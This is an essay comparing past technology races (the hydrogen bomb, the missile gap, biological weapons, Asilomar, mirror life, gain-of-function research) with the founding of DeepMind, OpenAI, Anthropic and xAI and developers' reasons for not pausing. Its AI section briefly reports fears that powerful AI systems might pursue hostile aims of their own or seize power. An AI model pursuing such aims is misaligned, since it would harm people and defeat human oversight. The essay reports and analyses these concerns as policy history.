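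Truman asked what the Russians were able to do. The commission had answered that in November, and neither side disputed the answer. They disagreed on two questions that a nod about Soviet ability did not settle: whether the Russians would agree to stop if America did, and how much it would matter if the Russians went ahead alone.

The assumption that the Russians were working on the hydrogen bomb was nevertheless correct. A Soviet team was already studying it when the young physicist Andrei Sakharov joined in June 1948, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. But the Americans were guessing, since Holloway writes that they had no information about the Soviet bomb before its first test in August 1953. He also shows that American work helped drive the Soviet program. Intelligence from America had prompted the first Soviet interest, and Truman's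 decision and the later American tests each made the Soviet work more urgent.

### Who was first, and by how much?

The United States exploded its first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014), it yielded ten megatons, about 1,000 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, but needed a refrigeration plant the size of a small laboratory and could not have been used as a weapon. The Bravo test sixteen months later used a design that an aircraft could carry.

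The Soviet Union followed on 12 August 1953, apparently only nine months behind, which Strauss took as proof that Truman had decided just in time. But *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, classes the Soviet device as a large boosted fission bomb, meaning an atomic bomb strengthened with some fusion fuel. The American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb* dates the first full-fledged Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1955, which makes the gap three years.

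Herbert York, a physicist who later studied the decision, compared the tests on both sides and concluded that if the United States had done nothing until it saw the Soviet test of 1953, it would still have had time to build a hydrogen bomb and end up roughly level. He thought its far larger stock of atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime. Atomic bombs were also becoming more powerful. Two weeks after its first hydrogen test, the United States set off a pure fission bomb that probably yielded about 500 kilotons, nearly forty times the Hiroshima explosion. York's conclusion and the size of this bomb both support the six scientists who had thought that coming second would be tolerable.

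Bundy accepts York's technical argument but thinks that no president could have survived politically if he had held back alone and the Soviets had then seemed to break through. He believes Truman chose correctly on the evidence he had. But he complains that nobody showed Truman the third course Fermi and Rabi had sketched, in effect a ban on hydrogen bomb tests that each side could check from its own territory. There is no record that anyone asked the two men to develop the idea.

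### Would the Soviets have held back?

Sakharov became the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and later a dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Von Hippel (2017) writes in *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* that Sakharov, like the Americans, justified his weapons work by the danger of letting the other side have a monopoly. In his memoirs, Sakharov said that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, already understood what the weapon could do, and that they would have taken any American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and gone ahead anyway. He also dismissed the idea of an agreement like the one Fermi and Rabi had proposed.

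Sakharov's testimony is strong evidence against the six members who hoped to set an example. Acheson could not see in 1949 why Stalin would follow an American example, and neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave him a good reason. The testimony is weaker against Fermi and Rabi. Sakharov was 28 at the time of the debate and had no part in Stalin's decisions. More importantly, Fermi and Rabi's pledge did not depend on Soviet goodwill. The offer would probably have failed, but America would have lost little by making it. If Stalin had refused, the delay would have been a few months. If he had signed and cheated, his first test would have revealed it, and York's comparison suggests that America could then have caught up.

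A test ban could keep the hydrogen bomb out of the world only if it came before anyone had tested one. In early 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, privately urged Secretary of State Dean Acheson to seek a ban before the first test. By then the programme had too much technical success and political support for Acheson to try to change the plan.

Oppenheimer's opposition to the Super later ended his career in government. It was one of the charges at the 1954 hearings that ended his security clearance. Gordon Gray, who chaired the board, dismissed that charge, but he still held that an adviser on such matters must genuinely believe the country cannot safely have less than the strongest possible offensive weapons. An adviser held to that standard could hardly have recommended restraint.

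### The missile gap

In the hydrogen bomb debate the Americans guessed correctly that the Soviet Union was building one too, but a few years later they overestimated its progress on missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach America, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In November the Gaither Report, a secret study by a panel that President Eisenhower had appointed, warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead in missiles.

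The fear was that a few hundred Soviet missiles could destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the country unable to strike back, which would tempt Moscow to attack or blackmail the United States. According to Belfield's *Are you really in a race?*, by the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred missiles perhaps by 1959, almost certainly by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem. He stayed out of RAND's generous pension scheme because he did not expect to live long enough to collect.

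In 1961, photographs from the first spy satellites showed how few missiles the Soviets had. By Ellsberg's account they had four, all at one site, when the Americans had about forty. An official estimate from that September put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, still a tiny fraction of the forecast. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and his bluff had helped to bring about the American build-up.

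Ellsberg also concluded that the Soviets had chosen not to build a disarming force in the three years after their first test, their only chance to have one. This made it hard to keep believing that they were bent on conquest as Hitler had been, and that belief had made the race seem necessary.

Belfield estimates that the mistake brought forward the development and stockpiling of these missiles by around five years. The claim about stockpiling is easier to accept than the one about development, because the United States had already tried and failed to launch such a missile in June 1957, before Sputnik or the Gaither Report. Long-range missiles were coming anyway, and the fear mostly affected how many the country built and how fast. Learning the truth did not reverse the build-up, and by 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles.

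It was also the second such error in a few years. Between 1954 and 1957, American intelligence credited the Soviets with hundreds of long-range bombers of one type. The Soviets had only 30 of them in 1956, and the planes could not reach the continental United States. In response, the Americans expanded their bomber fleet to more than 2,500.

### Biological weapons: one side stops

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States had been developing these weapons since the Second World War. Nixon's advisers argued that germs were slow and unpredictable in battle, and that nuclear weapons already deterred any attack that germs might deter. They also saw a danger in showing the world how to make a cheap weapon of mass killing, since such a weapon would help countries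 without nuclear weapons far more than it would help the United States.

The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling these weapons, but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted to the programme only in 1992.

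Soviet leaders had their own version of the rival argument. According to Belfield, they believed America was ahead in genetics and assumed it would cheat on the convention, so they cheated too. In fact Nixon had closed the American programme. Sakharov said Soviet leaders would have reacted in much the same way in 1950, taking real American restraint for a trick. This is a strong reason to doubt that stopping first will persuade a distrustful rival to stop.

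However, Soviet cheating did little to weaken the reasons for Nixon's decision. His advisers thought America could do without biological weapons whatever the Soviets did, and nobody has shown that the secret Soviet programme gave Moscow any leverage over Washington. The six scientists of 1949 had likewise argued that existing weapons made the Super unnecessary. The argument succeeded in 1969, when the armed forces had little attachment to biological weapons.

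### Asilomar and mirror life

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumours into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and he held off. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments of this kind.

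About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda. The participants agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that became stricter as the risk increased. One rule required bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into binding conditions for its grants in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

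Asilomar was therefore a short pause followed by regulated building. It worked partly because researchers gave up little by stopping. Almost all of them depended on public grants, so funders could enforce the rules, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. Genentech, the company that did most to create it, was founded in 1976. Scientists who paused risked losing a discovery to a competitor, but the pause was general and lasted only months.

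In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could spread through people, animals and plants. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other, and all known life uses the same hand for each type. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. The scientists recommended that nobody make one unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

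"Confronting risks of mirror life" estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so it was asking researchers to give up a prospect rather than an existing product. It also didn't have to overcome the argument that a rival might get there first, because whoever did would be as exposed as everyone else, as with the fear of igniting the atmosphere. The proposal hasn't yet faced a hard test, because nobody has come close enough to making a mirror bacterium to be tempted to go ahead.

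### Gain-of-function research

Research that makes a virus more dangerous in order to study it is a mixed case. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

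The scientists who defended this work said that nature might produce a pandemic strain at any time, so it was better to learn in a secure laboratory which mutations to look for and to prepare vaccines. In this argument, nature takes the place of the enemy who will build the weapon anyway. Critics also feared a pandemic, but they warned that an altered virus might escape, or someone might copy the published method, and the research would then have caused the pandemic it was meant to prevent. They also doubted that knowing a few mutations in advance would speed up a vaccine much.

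The argument that nature might create the threat first has a weakness that the argument about rivals lacks. A hostile state building a bomb will create that danger whether or not anyone else does, but nature may never produce the combination of mutations that a laboratory selects, so the laboratory's work can add a danger that would not otherwise have existed. Defenders can reply that the individual mutations occur in wild viruses, and that nobody can tell which warning signs matter without experiments.

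American policy has moved back and forth. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped this work for about a year from January 2012. In October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and in December 2017 it lifted the pause and began to review proposals one by one. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, due to take effect in May 2025. The day before that date, President Trump signed an order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in China and certain other countries, and suspended it in the United States until a new policy was ready. The order gave officials 120 days to write that policy, but they missed the September deadline. By then the National Institutes of Health had suspended dozens of projects.

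### What separates the cases?

The table compares the cases on four points, as they stood when people had to decide.

| Case | Was a rival believed to be building? | Did it promise an advantage? | Could others check restraint? | What already depended on going on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Yes, correctly but without direct evidence | Yes to the Joint Chiefs, hardly any to the scientific advisers | Tests yes, research no | A large atomic weapons programme, but little work on the Super itself |
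| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Yes, wrongly | Yes, a disarming first strike | Poorly until satellites arrived | Air Force programmes and their contractors |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Yes, on thin evidence | Little for a nuclear power | No | One modest military programme |
| Asilomar, 1975 | No enemy, only competing laboratories | Scientific credit | Largely, through grants | A young field with almost no industry |
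| Mirror life, since 2024 | No | None from being first | Partly, through funders | A handful of laboratories |
| Gain-of-function research, since 2011 | No, but nature might produce the same virus | Possibly better vaccines and surveillance | Partly, through grants | An established field |

People have usually raced to build when they believed they had a rival, and held back when they did not. Those in both races believed they had one, while the scientists involved in Asilomar and mirror life did not. Biological weapons are the exception, because Nixon stopped the US programme even though he suspected the Soviets had one and could not check on it. So neither believing in a rival nor being unable to check on it is enough to cause a race.

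Expected advantage fits these cases better. People raced when they thought a weapon would be decisive and held back when they thought it would not. But these judgements could be wrong. The Joint Chiefs and the General Advisory Committee assessed the hydrogen bomb in the same winter and disagreed completely about its military value. York's later comparison favours the committee, but Truman had listened to the chiefs.

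Money and careers explain less about how races start than one might expect, but they matter a great deal for whether anyone can stop later. Few people worked on the Super in October 1949, and Truman chose it anyway. By the time Bush faced the problem of stopping in 1952, both countries had very large programmes. The American weapons complex eventually had operations in some 32 states. The whole Soviet nuclear project involved more than 600,000 people in 1951, including uranium miners in Eastern Europe, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). The biologists gave their warnings before an industry had grown up around the work. The difficulty of stopping a large programme is a practical reason to warn early, although early warnings rest on weaker evidence and are easier to dismiss.

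Six cases cannot show which of these four conditions matters most. The conditions tend to occur together, since rivals pursue and governments fund weapons that could give a great advantage. The cases are also not a fair sample, because they are well known only because somebody raced or publicly stopped. A dangerous project that its scientists quietly dropped would leave little trace. The restraint also differed from case to case. The Asilomar pause lasted months, the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons convention from the start, and the restraint on mirror life may not last ten years. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have accepted a test ban in 1950.

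The cases can test claims that something always happens. They refute the claim that a warning of catastrophe must lead to a race. They also refute the claim that belief in a race is always a mistake, since the Soviet hydrogen bomb was real. And they count against the idea that a great power never gives up a weapon it thinks its enemy has. Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the United States kept to his decision for more than twenty years before Moscow admitted to its own program.

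## How did warnings about superintelligence lead to the founding of AI companies?

In 2010 superintelligence seemed at least as far off as mirror bacteria do now. Most AI researchers thought human-level machines were too distant to discuss. The people who worried about them were a small circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had co-founded the Singularity Institute to work on the problem. But several people who took the warning seriously founded companies to build the machines, and those companies now lead the field.

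### DeepMind

Shane Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, met the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009. The next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, an activist and childhood friend of Hassabis. They meant to build AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems, as TIME reported in 2023.

In a 2011 interview, Legg ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance that humanity would die out within a year of machines reaching roughly human level at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes his answer as a sign of how calmly AI developers discuss such odds.

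The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before trying to build it. Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem. He said nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work, so abstract analysis of its safety would be shaky. His reply is an early form of the learning argument. One reader replied that understanding how such a machine might work is different from trying to build one, and that researchers could check a design for safety before they explored it. Legg also thought too few people knew about the risk, but he feared that wider awareness could lead to an arms race if large companies or governments started to panic in secret.

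DeepMind found its first major investor through people who were warning about superintelligence. In August 2010, Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran with backing from the technology investor Peter Thiel. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), which is based on interviews with more than 80 people, Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis had prepared for a year. He knew that Thiel loved chess, and he had once been the world's second-best player under 14. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million. Elon Musk invested later, after Hassabis told him that a colony on Mars would not protect people if superintelligent machines followed them there.

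The founders believed they were the right people to protect the world from AI because they understood its risks. Hassabis also planned to avoid a race by gathering the best AI developers in a single team, according to a LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind. This made his case for building AI more coherent than most, because a team without competitors can slow down when the work becomes dangerous. But the plan would fail as soon as someone else started a second team.

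Hassabis had also told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two of his students auctioned themselves after a breakthrough in image recognition. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and Google won at $44 million. Hassabis concluded that a small company could not compete for talent and sold DeepMind to Google for $650 million. He and his co-founders insisted that nobody use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions, which is good evidence that the founders meant what they said about safety.

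### OpenAI

The warnings reached a much wider audience in 2014 with *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, he argued that AI might advance quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it, and that the result could be an extremely powerful agent whose goals conflict with human interests. Bostrom also warned that developers racing each other would be tempted to skimp on safety.

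Musk and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, both read it. Early in 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. On 25 May he emailed Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was coming anyway, he thought it better for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages released through a lawsuit and by OpenAI itself.

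This is the argument about beating a rival, with Google in place of Nazi Germany. Altman doesn't explain why AI can't be stopped or what would be wrong with Google developing it. A month later he sent Musk a plan for a laboratory that would create the first general AI, treat safety as a "first-class requirement", and use the technology for "individual empowerment". Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use it when the right course was unclear. Altman also proposed delaying a public letter he had been preparing about regulation until the laboratory was under way. Musk answered, "Agree on all". The exchange later became a court exhibit, according to The Verge (2026).

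Musk's own reason for fearing Google came from Larry Page, its co-founder and chief executive. At Musk's birthday party in July 2015, Page described a future in which many kinds of intelligence competed and the best won. Musk said this would mean the end of humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk later called the insult the last straw. If Page really thought this way, there was a case for keeping Google from building superintelligence first, since even a perfectly obedient AI would be dangerous in the hands of someone who did not mind machines replacing people. But the quarrel can't have prompted the plan, because Musk had already agreed to it in June.

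DeepMind's new ethics board, which was meant to keep DeepMind safe and included Musk, held its first meeting on 14 August 2015 at his rocket company, SpaceX. *The Infinity Machine* describes Hassabis as angry that Musk and another guest, the investor Reid Hoffman, listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard to double-cross him. The emails show that Musk had already agreed to help start a rival about seven weeks before the meeting.

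OpenAI opened as a non-profit in December 2015. Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding so that OpenAI would not sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. In emails that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone could release technology that might endanger humanity.

OpenAI's founders said publicly that AI should be spread widely. Co-founder Greg Brockman told a journalist's fact-checker that many agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. Spreading AI widely addresses the danger that whoever controls it will misuse it, but does little about the danger from the technology itself. It may even increase that danger, since more people would be able to build an unsafe system. Someone whose name is redacted in the archive raised this objection with Musk in January 2016. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist,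 replied that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk answered "Yup".

In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its chance of success would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, and that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. That rule would also have justified the missile build-up of the late 1950s. It makes sense when underestimating a rival is the only serious mistake, but overestimating a rival in AI meant hurrying towards a technology that Musk himself thought might destroy humanity.

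### What the trial revealed

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and later sued the company, accusing Altman and others of turning a charity into a business. The trial in Oakland in spring 2026 produced evidence about what the founders had wanted.

OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had tried to own more than half of a for-profit OpenAI and ultimately cared about winning the race with Google (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Brockman testified that when Musk left, he planned to start a competing AGI effort inside Tesla because the most important thing was to have a counterweight to Google. According to Lopatto (2026), Musk had told Brockman that OpenAI had zero chance of being that counterweight. Another OpenAI employee testified that Musk called him a "jackass" for questioning the Tesla plan (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

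These witnesses were on the side Musk was suing, but the older emails support their testimony. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a September 2017 email in which Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they shared his worry that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". For that reason, they wrote, they did not want a company structure in which Musk himself could become a dictator. People who believe that AGI would give its owner absolute power have reason to distrust their own partners as well as their rivals, and a partner who leaves may become another competitor.

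The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to Tabios's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018, two months after Musk left, OpenAI published a charter meant to limit the harm it might do by competing. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It said that if another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

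OpenAI's promise to give way to another careful developer addresses a weakness in the careful-builder argument. If the aim is only for someone careful to be first, a careful company should be glad to lose to another. The promise could in principle have turned a race among well-meaning developers into a joint project.

But the promise left OpenAI to decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, at the point when OpenAI had the most to lose by saying yes. The founders' history suggests that few rivals, if any, would count as careful enough. They had started OpenAI in 2015 because they did not trust DeepMind, even though DeepMind's founders had talked about extinction for years and had demanded an ethics board from Google.

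OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause for any competitor. Its board came closest in November 2023, when the directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him to build AI that would benefit humanity. In the following days they discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge, but it did not happen. Investors pressured the board, employees threatened to follow Altman out, and he returned within five days. The episode did not test the clause itself, because the directors acted out of distrust of Altman and had not found that Anthropic was about to reach AGI. But it suggests that a board trying to honour the clause would face the same pressure from people whose money and jobs depended on OpenAI continuing to compete.

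At the trial, Brockman estimated that OpenAI was 80 percent of the way to AGI. Anyone who believes this should ask whether a careful rival now has an even chance of building AGI within two years, although his estimate is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

### Anthropic

Musk's departure left OpenAI short of money, and in 2019 it formed a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Dario Amodei, who led the work on its large language model GPT-3, thought the deal was making OpenAI too commercial, according to Metz and colleagues. Five people told them that Amodei and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman and left when it refused. In 2021 about 15 of the researchers started Anthropic.

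Amodei has disputed part of this. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that the group left over the Microsoft deal or over commercialization as such, and said that people with their own vision of how to develop AI safely should carry it out instead of arguing with someone else's. Musk says they lost trust in Altman's leadership. In these accounts, Amodei's group no longer believed OpenAI would be careful enough under Altman.

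In its 2023 statement of core views, which did not mention the quarrel, Anthropic argued that AI might soon have as great an impact as the industrial revolution, that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably, and that competition could push developers to deploy systems they couldn't trust. Together with the company's case for studying the most advanced models, this combines the learning argument with the careful-builder argument. The combination is more demanding than either alone. A company could study advanced models while staying a little behind its rivals, but it has to keep up with them if it also wants to set an example.

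At first Anthropic held back. It had a version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but kept it for safety research because it didn't want to speed up the field. Anthropic gave up the chance to release the first popular chatbot, but OpenAI started the rush anyway. Anthropic began releasing Claude in 2023, when the gap between Claude and what the public already had was smaller. Later that year it accepted investments of up to $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google, which owned DeepMind.

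### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. That same month he set up a new AI company, xAI, which he launched in July. Hagy (2023) noted that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build a superintelligence that would not. Musk was again using the careful-builder argument, now with OpenAI as one of the builders he distrusted. By June 2025 he still argued that someone would build AI whatever he did, but no longer that his taking part would make anyone safer. AI was "happening whether I do it or not", he said, so he could be a spectator or a participant, and he would rather participate. He thought the result would probably be good, but would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't.

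Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and then changed his mind, left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company promised to make no other product until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that the need for sales would not rush it, although investors would have to fund it for years with nothing to sell. It also planned to advance its systems' abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. This plan repeated the careful-builder argument while trying to avoid the commercial pressure that Amodei's group had reportedly objected to at OpenAI.

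### Did the warnings speed AI up?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took it seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this, though *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) leaves out the "might". Yudkowsky is unlikely to have taken Altman's remarks as a compliment, because he believes that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

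Altman was partly teasing, but the introduction to Thiel did happen. The warnings also helped with recruitment. OpenAI's standard offer in early 2016 was a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of about $125,000, and Brockman said that one candidate earning $800,000 a year at Facebook was very close to accepting. When DeepMind prepared counteroffers to OpenAI's founding staff, Altman said his recruits were not worried, because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. A lab with an ordinary commercial purpose would have had to pay more for the same people.

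Musk now thinks he made the race worse. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total grip on AI, but that doing so had sped up the field. He cited Anthropic's split from OpenAI and later success as an effect he had not foreseen, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Musk had just lost his case against OpenAI and had good reason to regret creating it. But his statement also reflects badly on his own judgement in 2015, and it fits what happened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it to the general public. Within months of ChatGPT's release, it hurried out its own chatbot, Bard. Investors thought Google had fallen behind, and its shares were down 11 percent three months after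 ChatGPT appeared.

There is a good case that all this would have happened anyway, because the following developments didn't depend on anyone's fear of extinction. The bidders for Hinton and his students in 2012 included Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu, which wanted better products. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. That year a team at Baidu showed that AI models improve predictably as developers add data and make them larger, a pattern that later persuaded OpenAI to spend heavily on larger models. The engineers behind LaMDA grew tired of Google's caution, left, and released a public chatbot called Character.AI two months before ChatGPT.

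Microsoft's investment in OpenAI did not come from warnings about superintelligence. In emails shown at the trial, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI" and complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a supplier of chips. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports that Microsoft acted partly because it feared losing out to Amazon's cloud business. An investor with these motives would have backed some AI laboratory sooner or later.

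The commercial explanation is convincing about whether there would be a race, but less convincing about when it would start and who would be in it. Microsoft needed a laboratory to invest in, and it chose OpenAI, which existed because Musk and Altman were afraid of Google. Character.AI drew far less attention than ChatGPT, and nothing suggests that it would have alarmed Google as much. The warnings therefore probably brought the race forward, perhaps by a few years, though this can't be tested. Several leading companies are also run by people who talk about extinction because of those warnings. Anyone who defends the founders has to argue that having such people in charge is worth more than the lost time.

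Hassabis had wanted a single careful team. But in June 2026, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a race to the bottom among the leading laboratories.

### Who founds such a company?

Each of these founders thought their company would be more careful than those already in the field. There is reason to expect people who believe this to be overconfident, even if they are honest and well informed.

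Suppose that starting another AI company would do more harm than good, and that ten people who understand the danger each independently consider starting one. If each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that their company would help, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The public then hears from a sincere founder who has thought hard about the risk and concluded that joining is right, while few people hear of those who decided against it. In reality, the founders read the same books and talked to one another, so their mistakes would tend to coincide. That makes it more likely that nobody goes ahead, but also more likely that several do so at once.

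A founder's confidence is therefore weak evidence that the company is a good idea. Their belief that they will be careful is especially weak evidence, because someone who doubted it would have had no reason to start the company.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a stronger claim, that the people who really understood the threat did not start AI companies, and that those who did had found some way to convince themselves all would be well. Yudkowsky and Soares say they spoke to many of the founders beforehand. But the claim is nearly impossible to refute, because anyone who founds a company counts as not having understood. It also fits some founders badly. A year after DeepMind began, Legg allowed for a 50 percent chance of extinction, so he hardly believed that all would be well. He only needed to believe that DeepMind would improve the odds. By 2023 he was more hopeful, and told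 TIME there was a 70 percent chance that by 2028 researchers would solve the problem of making powerful AI behave as intended.

People who choose not to start AI companies are a selected group too, because those most convinced that the problem is hopeless are the least likely to start one. Their pessimism needs independent evidence as much as the founders' optimism does.

Selection continues inside the companies because employees who lose faith in their leaders' caution tend to leave, as Amodei and Sutskever did. Those who remain are on average more comfortable with the pace of development. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that the company had changed from a research organization where people talked about AGI safety into one more focused on products. When people who leave start their own company, their former employer loses some of its critics and also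 faces a new competitor.

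## Why do AI developers say they must go on, and do they mean it?

Dario Amodei left OpenAI with colleagues who no longer trusted it to be careful enough. Five years later he was running Anthropic, whose models were among the most capable in the world, and people could fairly ask why he kept building them.

Amodei gave his fullest answer in January 2026, in an essay called *The Adolescence of Technology*. He defined powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, which could run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed, and he thought it might be only one or two years away. He asked readers to picture "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and to worry about it as a national security adviser would. The geniuses might have hostile aims of their own. If they obeyed, a terrorist could use them to kill millions, or a dictator to dominate the world.

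Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that building AI takes little more than data and computing power, so if one company stopped, others would get there nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on. He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop, given the technology's value and the lack of any way to enforce a deal.

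Amodei thought only a slight slowdown was possible. If the democracies denied chips and chip-making machines to autocracies, they could gain a lead of a few years and use part of it to build AI more carefully. Laws and industry standards could restrain the companies at home. This plan combines the rival argument with the careful-builder argument. But Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even these measures because there was so much money to be made.

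The first half of his argument is strong, since Anthropic had several capable competitors that could keep building AI without its permission. The second half, that no autocracy would agree to stop, is a forecast of how governments would answer an offer that nobody had yet made. It is also an argument about incentives, which Amodei criticizes when others make one about AI. In the same essay, he writes that those who think AI will inevitably seize power have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. History gives his forecast some support, since the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and then broke it, but that ban had no inspections.

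### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a public commitment that was hard to reconcile with this argument. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

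On 24 February Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the promise. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." In the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The company added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

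In a blog post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons. Its models now passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. The US government had lost interest in safety rules. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It said it had decided against this because it would defeat the purpose of the policy.

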